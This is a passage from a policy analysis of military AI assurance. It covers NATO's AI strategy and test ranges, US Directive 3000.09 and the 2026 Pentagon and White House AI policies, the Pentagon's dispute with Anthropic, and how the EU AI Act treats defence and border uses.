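Allied leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy at the Washington summit in July 2024. In it, NATO distinguished AI built for specific tasks from models with many purposes, and called for using generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable. It also aimed to have the "key elements" of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEV&V), the technical work that produces evidence for assurance.

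The 2021 strategy said only that national test centres "could" support NATO's AI ambitions. The new strategy committed NATO to using the test centres linked to DIANA, a NATO agency that helps start-ups develop technology for military and civilian use. Those centres were meant to be able to judge whether an AI application was safe and complied with the principles.

The plan was still at an early stage. NATO admitted that it needed to better understand which skilled testers, laboratories, safety bodies and certification services existed before it could develop a "baseline recommendation" on testing and certification. A recommendation would leave allies free to keep their own methods, and NATO would be drafting it after its own certificate was supposed to be ready.

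More test sites have since opened. Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden signed a letter of intent in June 2025 to create a network of NATO Innovation Ranges. The Finnish range, which specialises in communications, held the first event that December. In March 2026 the Latvian range for uncrewed systems began its first campaign of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEV&V). A range like Latvia's could provide evidence that a questionnaire cannot, such as images from a drone flying low over wet ground.

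DIANA's own network is larger, with 182 test centres in 28 countries, but it is weaker evidence of progress on AI. NATO announced that figure in March 2024, before the revised strategy, and the centres serve many kinds of technology. The total does not show how many can test AI, or whether two of them would test the same ship-recognition software the same way. No common method for AI tests at these sites appears to be public.

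Pressure to move quickly has since grown. In June 2025 allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into their forces within 24 months at most, partly through NATO standards for approving products. In March 2026 Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommended that NATO develop a practical framework for using AI that gives military objectives priority over "abstract benchmarks". The Atlantic Council think tank produced the study in partnership with the office of NATO's chief scientist. Giving objectives priority is sensible if a benchmark bears no relation to the mission, but a commander would badly need to know about the Dutch vehicle detector's poor score at low altitude, which was also a benchmark result.

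### The report on human control

NATO's principles call for "appropriate human-machine interaction" but don't explain what makes it appropriate. In January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization, which runs joint research for the allies, published a report to try to fill this gap. The report covers meaningful human control, the idea that people should have real influence over what a military AI system does.

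The researchers found broad agreement that meaningful human control was necessary, but much less agreement on what it meant. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, they concluded that control depends on the people, the organization and the technology together, and needs attention throughout a system's life. They rejected the view that an engineer can add it to a machine as a feature.

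The analyst who receives alerts from the ship-recognition software has formal control because she can press a button marked "reject". But she has little real control if she sees 200 alerts an hour and does not know that fishing gear confuses the software. Her training, workload and the design of the screen all affect whether she can catch the mistake.

The report offers 17 methods for improving control, including design guidelines, training for organizations and ways to measure whether operators understand the situation. Its "holistic bowtie model" shows how methods aimed at individuals, systems, organizations and society affect one another. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the researchers saw no universal solution and hoped that others would use the methods in further research.

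The measures of an operator's understanding are the most promising part for assurance. The navy could show analysts a mix of correct and incorrect alerts and count how many mistakes they caught. But the report is research, and no ally has to use its methods. It also gives a buyer little basis for rejecting a system, because it lists 17 possible methods without setting a minimum requirement. Other defence researchers are already building on the task group's earlier work, as in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, so the group may influence national guidance before it influences any NATO standard.

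### How the NATO Innovation Fund uses the principles

The NATO Innovation Fund gives companies a direct financial reason to take the principles seriously. Twenty-four allies back the €1 billion fund, which invests in start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) explains how the fund reviews a company before investing and every year afterwards.

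The fund uses five criteria. It considers how a company fits the fund's strategy, including the company's chances of financial success, and whether the technology could solve an important defence problem. It examines the company's leadership and its procedures for safety and accountability. It then identifies possible harms and ways to reduce them. Finally, it assesses the company, its business strategy and its technology against NATO's principles and international law.

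If the fund finds a problem after investing, it works with the company on an action plan. For a start-up making ship-recognition software, this could mean testing the software on more fishing boats before selling it to a navy. An investor can ask for such changes early, while the software is still cheap to alter, and a young company that needs money has good reason to agree. The fund therefore probably has the most influence over firms that no defence ministry has yet approached.

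The policy sets no minimum score for any principle and does not state whether the fund has ever rejected a company for breaching one. The fund also considers commercial and military criteria, which may conflict with the principles. The annual reviews cover the EU's AI Act as well as NATO's principles, so if a company improved its testing after a review, an outsider could not easily tell which of the two had prompted the change.

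### Whether the principles bind anyone

The principles have shaped later NATO documents. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO applied all six principles to drones and other machines that use AI, and called the principles a "common baseline". When allies wrote principles for biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024, they reused the AI principles on law and responsibility almost word for word. The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body, says in its AI handbook that human commanders remain responsible for complying with NATO principles. According to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*, Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, has said that the review board exists to ensure the principles are not just theoretical.

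General wording can also be useful at the start. In 2021, thirty governments agreed that AI needed testing within a defined use, but they would probably have struggled to agree on an acceptable error rate for ships. Engineers can add the numbers later, and a broad principle need not change whenever the technology does. NATO expected the principles to lead to "more detailed AI best practices".

Five years later, that detail is still not public. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of recommended practices for US agencies, had already warned of a gap between high-level goals and concrete action. NATO's wording widens that gap. Three of its six principles rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", and a fourth applies the law "as applicable". An official who wants to approve a system can usually argue that its level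 of human involvement is appropriate, and the text gives an opponent little basis for disputing this.

The Orange Book was far more precise than NATO's reliability principle and still left room for dispute, but its evaluators could refuse a rating. NATO has given nobody a comparable public power to fail an AI system under that principle. NATO's own staff will have to comply with the certificate once it is issued, but a national army can ignore it without any obvious penalty.

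## American military AI rules and their revision, 2020 to 2026

NATO's AI principles came largely from the Pentagon, and so did the NATO toolkit that has never been made public. The United States is the alliance's largest military buyer and a major supplier of weapons and software to other members. A company that changes its product to suit the Pentagon may well sell the same product in Europe, so American rules can affect allied forces even if NATO doesn't adopt them. In 2026 the Trump administration changed several of those rules.

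### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main binding rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to the armed services, military commands and defence agencies, and affects companies only through the weapons those bodies order.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may first find and rank possible targets.

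Suppose the US Army wanted to use a vehicle detector like the Dutch one. If the software ran on an unarmed scout drone and marked trucks for an analyst, the directive would not apply. If the drone carried a missile and an operator chose each truck, the army would have to test the weapon and have lawyers review it. If the drone chose the truck and fired by itself, three senior officials would also have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

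At the first stage, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from the operator. At the second stage, they check test results from realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures. They also check the operators' training, the legal review and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended.

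Some autonomous weapons do not need these approvals, mainly supervised defences against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive is more specific about updates than NATO's reliability principle. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Smaller changes still require testing to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. The harmful update to the Dutch detector would therefore have required a new test, but not necessarily the low-altitude test that exposed the fault. The directive sets no maximum error rate either. It calls for reducing failures to "acceptable levels" and leaves officials to decide what those are.

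Even defence officials have misdescribed the directive. In June 2026 one told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop" when forces used autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, corrected a similar mistake that a colonel made in 2021. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

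### Rules and advice before 2025

The directive made the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles binding for AI in weapons. It also required the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to issue guidance on testing AI and to help turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Project teams could often depart from that guidance if they had a good reason.

The Responsible AI Toolkit, the interactive checklist that Pentagon staff later adapted for NATO, was even further from a binding rule. It helped teams assess their own projects. A manager who ignored it might miss a useful question about training data but would not break department policy, as fielding an autonomous weapon without the required senior approvals would.

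For one class of system, then, the United States had named officials who could refuse approval. NATO copied the principles but not that power.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration calls the Department of War, signed a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three memoranda that day on AI, data and innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He added that the department had to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

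The Pentagon must therefore be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing future models. Managers of the strategy's seven leading projects must report monthly on how fast they are deploying AI. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a funding review.

Hegseth listed test and evaluation, certification and permission to operate on a network among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so its requirements appear to fall within that power. But the directive allows only the deputy secretary to waive its senior review, and the strategy does not exempt the directive from the board's power. It is therefore unclear which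 rule would prevail if the board wanted to skip a test.

The strategy also calls for different parts of the department to accept one another's network approvals quickly. This mutual recognition within one government saves time, but if the first office didn't test a model properly, the others will rely on a poorly tested model too.

The sharpest break with earlier policy is in a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", which rejects AI models with "ideological 'tuning'" and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to align existing AI guidance with the strategy. The text does not mention the 2020 principles.

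### Memorandum-11

President Donald Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced National Security Memorandum-25, which President Joe Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden's memorandum set up governance frameworks for AI and promoted international collaboration, according to a summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*.

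Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Both descriptions fit parts of Memorandum-11, but it contains more about assurance than EPIC's headline suggests.

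One of Memorandum-11's four policy pillars, "Assurance", requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to support this with testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for lawful use. The memorandum's definition of robustness is in one respect more demanding than NATO's principle, which calls for tests within a system's defined use. Memorandum-11 defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". By that definition, the Dutch detector's low score at a few metres' altitude would count as a lack of robustness even if its makers had never meant it to fly so low.

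The memorandum also set deadlines for new work on testing. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard TEV&V methods to White House officials. The methods would then be published "where appropriate". Other officials had to plan an AI test range for national security uses. If the methods are good and become public, they could do more to make testing consistent than NATO's principles have so far.

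The memorandum hardly mentions allies. It requires the State Department to prepare a strategy for sharing findings with them about threats from foreign AI, but it does not require American test methods to match NATO's or give allies access to test results. The January strategy presents allies mainly as a source of access, capabilities, investment and insights.

### Which duties remain

Memorandum-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised text appears to be public as of 6 December, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force. A delay would not be surprising, since the terms are in dispute. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

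| Rule or guidance | Force | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon | Apparently in force, with an update overdue |
| AI principles (2020) | Bind the Pentagon for AI in weapons, through the directive | Neither 2026 text withdraws them by name |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Advice | Has a new name, and still used the 2020 principles in August |
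| National Security Memorandum-25 (2024) | Bound national security agencies | Memorandum-11 replaced it |
| "Any lawful use" clause | Binds suppliers that sign it | Due in all Pentagon contracts for AI services since July |

Directive 3000.09 relies on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to set standards for realistic tests, approve test plans for major weapons, and decide when a changed system needs more testing. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel, and one senior leader. The testing requirements remain, but a smaller staff has less time to question test plans, and the Pentagon is now trying to field more AI.

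The next demand on those testers may come from Autonomous Warfare Command, a proposed headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026. Officials want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 with powers like those of an armed service, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The current directive would apply to it as to any other command. Officials plan to consult Congress on its buying powers by the end of December, but according to their memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass legislation.

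Congress could protect the directive's duties by putting them into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The panel's vote is not binding, but the Barrier Removal Board could not waive such rules if they became law.

### How buying regulates AI companies

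A government can use its purchasing contracts to regulate companies. A contract directly binds only the company that signs it, but an AI company usually builds one model for many customers, so a term that affects the model affects all of those customers. The term can also bind subcontractors, which may never have dealt with the Pentagon.

The 2026 texts rely heavily on this method. The 30-day rule favours companies that can deliver new models quickly. Under Memorandum-11, agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system on which troops depend. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can make exceptions, for example to continue a test programme, but each can last only up to a year at a time and must be reported to the White House.

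Congress has also used purchasing rules to address security, directing the Pentagon in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 to write a security framework for the AI it buys and add it to those rules. The framework covers dangers such as tampering and model theft rather than accuracy, so a model that fails to recognise trucks could still meet every security requirement. The framework binds a supplier only when it is included in that supplier's contract.

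The "any lawful use" clause creates a more direct problem for AI assurance because it prevents developers from limiting their software to the uses they have tested. A developer that has tested its software only for alerting an analyst, for example, cannot forbid its use for choosing targets. The Pentagon can still limit the use itself, and the directive requires it to test autonomous weapons before using them. For other uses, such as summarising intelligence for a commander, the developer's refusal might have been the only thing that prompted anyone to test the software.

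There is still a good argument for the clause. An elected government, unlike a company, answers for how its armed forces behave. A unit that has planned an operation around a model needs to know that the supplier will not withdraw it halfway through. Hegseth's strategy and Memorandum-11 both rest on this concern, and an ally that depends on American software has good reason to share it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

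The first serious test of the new contract policy was a dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

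The disagreement over weapons was real, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, while Anthropic's terms would have barred the use of Claude in such a weapon even after Pentagon officials had approved it.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases its account of the break on a later court opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and demanded that the company accept the new term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered Pentagon contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude in the department's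 systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered it removed within 180 days.

Hegseth said troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". Anthropic replied in court that Congress wrote the supply chain risk law to stop hostile states and saboteurs, and that the company was American and had no ties to foreign adversaries.

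Hegseth had relied on two laws, which sent the case to two courts. CCIA, an American technology industry association, describes both rulings in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A California court temporarily blocked the designation in March, and Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that it was unconstitutional retaliation. She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after declaring it a risk, which did not fit "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

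The other case concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend it, and on 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The law defines a supply chain risk partly as the danger that someone will "sabotage", maliciously add functions to or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its conduct did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the list as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA sided with her and warned that openly negotiated licence terms, which its members have an obvious interest in keeping, could now count as a security risk.

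Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands for now.

The upheld designation covers Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, a narrower scope than the commercial ban Hegseth first announced. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor might find that easier than proving that no engineer on a military project had used Claude. The Pentagon's purchasing decision could therefore change which AI a company uses for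 civilian work, even though no law forbids using Claude there.

In the California case, government lawyers told the court that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). They offered this as a reason to worry about the supplier, but it is also a reason to be careful with a rule that puts new models into service within 30 days. A buyer that cannot inspect a model depends on tests of its behaviour and on trust in the company that made it. The Pentagon has been trying to shorten those tests while in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the companies.

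### The view from Estonia and the case for speed

By November 2026, European analysts saw the American change as a problem for NATO. ICDS (2026), the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, argued on 24 November that the United States had "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO’s AI Strategy". It said allies had begun to unite around common principles under American leadership, and Europeans had assumed that AI-enabled weapons bought from the United States would continue to comply with them. The centre now sees a cultural gap between the United States, which puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, and Europe, which does not treat speed as an end in itself.

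The January strategy supports much of this, especially in treating testing as a possible blocker. Memorandum-11 supports it less well, because its provisions on reliability, control, human accountability and common test methods all have counterparts of some form in NATO's principles. The directive Europeans would most want to keep is apparently still in force too. American policy has moved away from the priorities behind NATO's strategy more clearly than from its wording, which is loose enough to allow a great deal.

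Europe also wants to move quickly, so the disagreement is over what an army may leave out to go faster. The Estonian centre wants European allies to accelerate the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI and to build an AI industry that can work without the United States. NATO has its own 24-month limit for bringing new technology into service.

The administration first cites rivals to justify moving faster. According to Memorandum-11, competitors are fielding autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, and earlier American governments had burdened the armed forces with bureaucracy and dependence on single suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Barrier Removal Board, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

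The strongest evidence for this view is how quickly the models improve. An evaluation that takes a year would leave soldiers with a model several generations old, which may make more mistakes than the untested new one. Orange Book evaluations similarly left buyers of secure computers with outdated machines. Delay is therefore a safety risk too, and the Pentagon is right to be impatient with assurance procedures that don't account for it.

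But the argument justifies faster tests much better than it justifies fewer tests. Once a navy has collected its test pictures of ships, it can run a new model on them in an afternoon. Collecting the pictures is slow, but the navy only has to do it once and then add more as conditions change. A department that wanted both speed and evidence would spend heavily on test data and testers. The test range and common methods in Memorandum-11 are consistent with that approach, but the cut to the operational testing office works against it.

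### Whether a standard can outlast its sponsor

Alliance standards have lasted before despite American indifference. Other allies used NATO's AQAP quality standards for decades even though the United States did not impose them on its own contractors, and originator control survived the American freedom of information law. In both cases the other members relied on the rule in their daily work and would have lost something by dropping it.

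No contract between allies is yet known to depend on NATO's AI principles. Their text will probably survive anyway, because NATO decides by consensus and no government can rewrite it alone. But consensus also makes new standards harder to adopt. If the United States thought a common AI test would cause delays, it could block a NATO standardization agreement (STANAG) on its own, however many European armies wanted one.

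The other allies could still ask for evidence when they buy. If Norway wanted an American drone with autonomous targeting, it could require low-altitude test results in the contract, whatever the Pentagon had asked for. The manufacturer might agree to win the sale, but the American government would have to approve the transfer, and secrecy rules might keep the results from Norwegian engineers. A small buyer also has little chance of changing a general-purpose model designed for millions of customers.

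An alliance standard for AI can therefore hold without American leadership only if enough other members require it for purchases or for access to their networks. NATO's 2021 principles do not meet that condition. The United States could remain the main influence on allied practice despite its change of course, because the test methods ordered by Memorandum-11 would give suppliers a detailed text to follow, and NATO has not provided one. For allies, much depends on whether Washington publishes those methods.

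## Civilian AI law, its defence exemption and civilian standards, 2021 to 2026

The United States has no general federal law on civilian AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates civilian AI in detail but leaves military AI to national governments. A NATO standard can change testing only where it requires more than the law does. Twenty-three of NATO's 32 members belong to the EU, so across most of the alliance the Act determines how much a NATO standard could add.

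### The wording of the exclusion

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and excluded AI made or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia, which chaired the talks between governments later that year, justified the exclusion partly by pointing to the use of lethal force under defence policies. ECNL (2022), a European civil liberties group, thought this left the boundary unclear. It asked whether the law would cover a company that built a military system before any government had ordered one, and whether peacekeeping would count as military activity if it required no lethal force.

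The final text largely answers both questions. Article 2(3), as published by the Council of the EU, excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as anyone supplies or uses them, in original or modified form, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It makes no difference whether a public body or a private company does so. The exclusion therefore applies even when a company acts on its own initiative, and it does not depend on lethal force.

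The words "exclusively" and "in so far" tie the exclusion to a purpose, so a product does not escape the Act just because an army also buys it. Recital 24, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, covers the dual-use cases:

- If someone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies, and the user should make sure that the system complies.
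- If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the company should make sure that it complies, but the army's use stays outside the Act.
- If an army adopts a civilian system, its military use of that system is also outside the Act.

The recital gives two reasons for excluding military AI: EU countries have sole responsibility for their national security, and public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in military activities. But international law gives little guidance on AI assurance, because it restricts whom soldiers may attack but doesn't set an acceptable error rate for a vehicle detector.

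The hardest boundary to draw is between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it covers. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the two are difficult to separate in practice and that the exception fits poorly with EU case law. For example, soldiers on a border might use the same drone to look for foreign saboteurs and for people crossing irregularly. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a government could not safely label all border surveillance as national security.

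### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The Act's strictest testing duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed these duties in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. The table combines these changes with the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

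| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Transparency, such as marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but makers of existing systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark content |
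| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as border control and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* supports this, finding that only five countries had formally notified a contact point for enforcement and three more had notifications awaiting final national decisions. The same organisation's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under the first bans a year after they took effect.

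In December 2026, no company yet has to pass the Act's high-risk assessment or obtain NATO's promised certificate. But the EU has published its requirements, set a date for them to apply and provided for fines, none of which NATO has done for its certificate. For a large company, the EU fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start may keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A border agency that buys a detector early could therefore use it for more than two years after the rules start in December 2027 before the supplier has to show that the detector complies.

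### The same detector for an army and a border agency

Suppose a company makes software that finds vehicles and people in infrared images from drones. It sells one version to an army for reconnaissance and another to a border agency that wants to send patrols to people crossing at night. Both versions contain the same image-recognition model.

The army's version is outside the Act if the company supplies it only for military use. The army uses its regulations and its contract with the company to decide what the company must test, and the defence ministry supervises the result. If the software will run on a classified network, an accreditation authority must approve it too. None of these bodies has to find out how well the detector works at ten metres.

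The border agency's version will be a high-risk system from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* lists drones and surveillance towers that flag people near a land border so that patrols can respond. Before selling such a system, the company must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, and provide for logging and human oversight. The company must also make the system appropriately accurate and robust, and state its accuracy in the instructions.

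The company then does the conformity assessment itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* shows that independent assessors, called notified bodies, have a role in biometric systems such as face recognition, but not in other border systems. A maker of biometric systems can avoid outside assessment only by fully applying European standards or substitute specifications approved by the Commission. If neither exists by December 2027, face recognition will require outside assessment, while the maker of the drone detector will still assess its own work.

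A national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, can investigate afterwards. For border systems, this must be the data protection authority or a similarly independent body. The border agency must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

The same detector could fall outside the high-risk rules if the company sold it for another purpose. In the Commission's examples, software is not high-risk if it flags stolen vehicles at a crossing without assessing the people inside, or if it finds people in distress at sea solely to help rescuers. But software that detects people hidden in a vehicle and prompts a border check is high-risk.

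The company defines the intended purpose, so it may be tempted to describe a system that finds people as one that finds vehicles. The Act limits this by counting instructions, sales materials and technical documents as evidence of purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would also treat linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

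Under the draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The border agency's software would remain high-risk even if an officer checked every alert before sending a patrol. The American directive on autonomous weapons, by contrast, generally exempts a weapon from senior review if an operator selects each target.

Like NATO's reliability principle, the Act sets no maximum error rate. It does require the company to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. If the instructions say the drone should fly above 300 metres, but border guards are likely to fly lower under cloud, the company has to account for that risk. A careful engineer would test the software at low altitude, but the company might just add a warning to the instructions. Without an outside assessor, nobody would have to challenge that choice before the sale.

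The rules on updates leave a similar gap. The company needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change to the system's purpose. If the system keeps learning in use, changes the company planned and documented at the start do not count. The retraining that made the Dutch detector worse at low altitude therefore might or might not need a new assessment, depending on what the company had planned and whether it noticed the fault.

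If the company later sells the army's version to civilians, the exclusion does not cover that sale, and the new purpose determines its duties.

| Buyer and purpose | Position under the AI Act | Required test | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, for reconnaissance only | Outside | Whatever the army requires | Defence ministry and, for a classified network, an accreditation authority |
| Border agency, to send patrols to people | High-risk from December 2027 | The company's own conformity assessment | Data protection authority or similar body |
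| Border agency, to flag stolen vehicles | Inside, but outside the high-risk border uses | No conformity assessment for that use | Market surveillance authority, after the sale |
| Haulage firm buying the army's version, to count lorries in its yard | Inside, probably not high-risk | No conformity assessment | Market surveillance authority, after the sale |

The army's test results could help the company with a later high-risk sale, but secrecy rules might keep the results out of the technical file. The company would then have to repeat the tests on unclassified images. An army can also bring its own system under the Act without selling it, for example by lending its drones to look for flood victims. The Act would apply because the purpose is humanitarian, but a search unrelated to border control would not fall into the high-risk border category.

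### Conformity assessment and security accreditation

A company that sells to both civilian and military customers may need two kinds of approval. *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements*, a 2026 project report from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania, compares the EU's conformity assessment with NATO's security accreditation, which a system needs before use on NATO-controlled infrastructure.

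The report's main example is software that detects someone photographing classified information on a screen. A supplier selling it to a civilian office would have to consider EU rules on data protection, cybersecurity and AI. To sell it to a NATO headquarters, the supplier would also need approved encryption, operators with security clearances and a secure way to report incidents. The screen might need protection against eavesdroppers who reconstruct its contents from the electromagnetic signals it emits.

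MRU lists three civilian and three NATO layers of requirements and concludes that a system used in a NATO environment must satisfy all six. That conclusion is right for a product sold to both civilian and military markets, but too broad for one made only for military use, which is outside the AI Act. MRU acknowledges elsewhere that EU exemptions may apply.

MRU also advises designers to build for the strictest requirements, which it takes to be the military ones, and to treat the civilian version as a subset. That makes sense for encryption, but the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight have no clear counterpart in the security rules MRU describes. A company that started from the military version of a detector might have to redo much of the accuracy work for the border agency.

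A start-up can download the AI Act, but NATO's core security policies are classified or restricted. MRU had to rely on public summaries and academic studies, including work from its own project, so its account of the NATO side is less certain. MRU recommends that developers contact their national accreditation authority early, which is sensible when they cannot read the rules themselves.

Accreditation affects suppliers more immediately. An authority can keep a system off a network before anyone uses it, whereas makers will assess most high-risk systems under the Act themselves before putting them on the market. If NATO added AI test results to its accreditation requirements, it would have a check before use that the Act does not provide for the border detector. The security requirements MRU could identify do not include such a test.

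### Laws on frontier models

Civilian law has gone further than NATO in regulating the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required makers of models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. These makers must try to provoke dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

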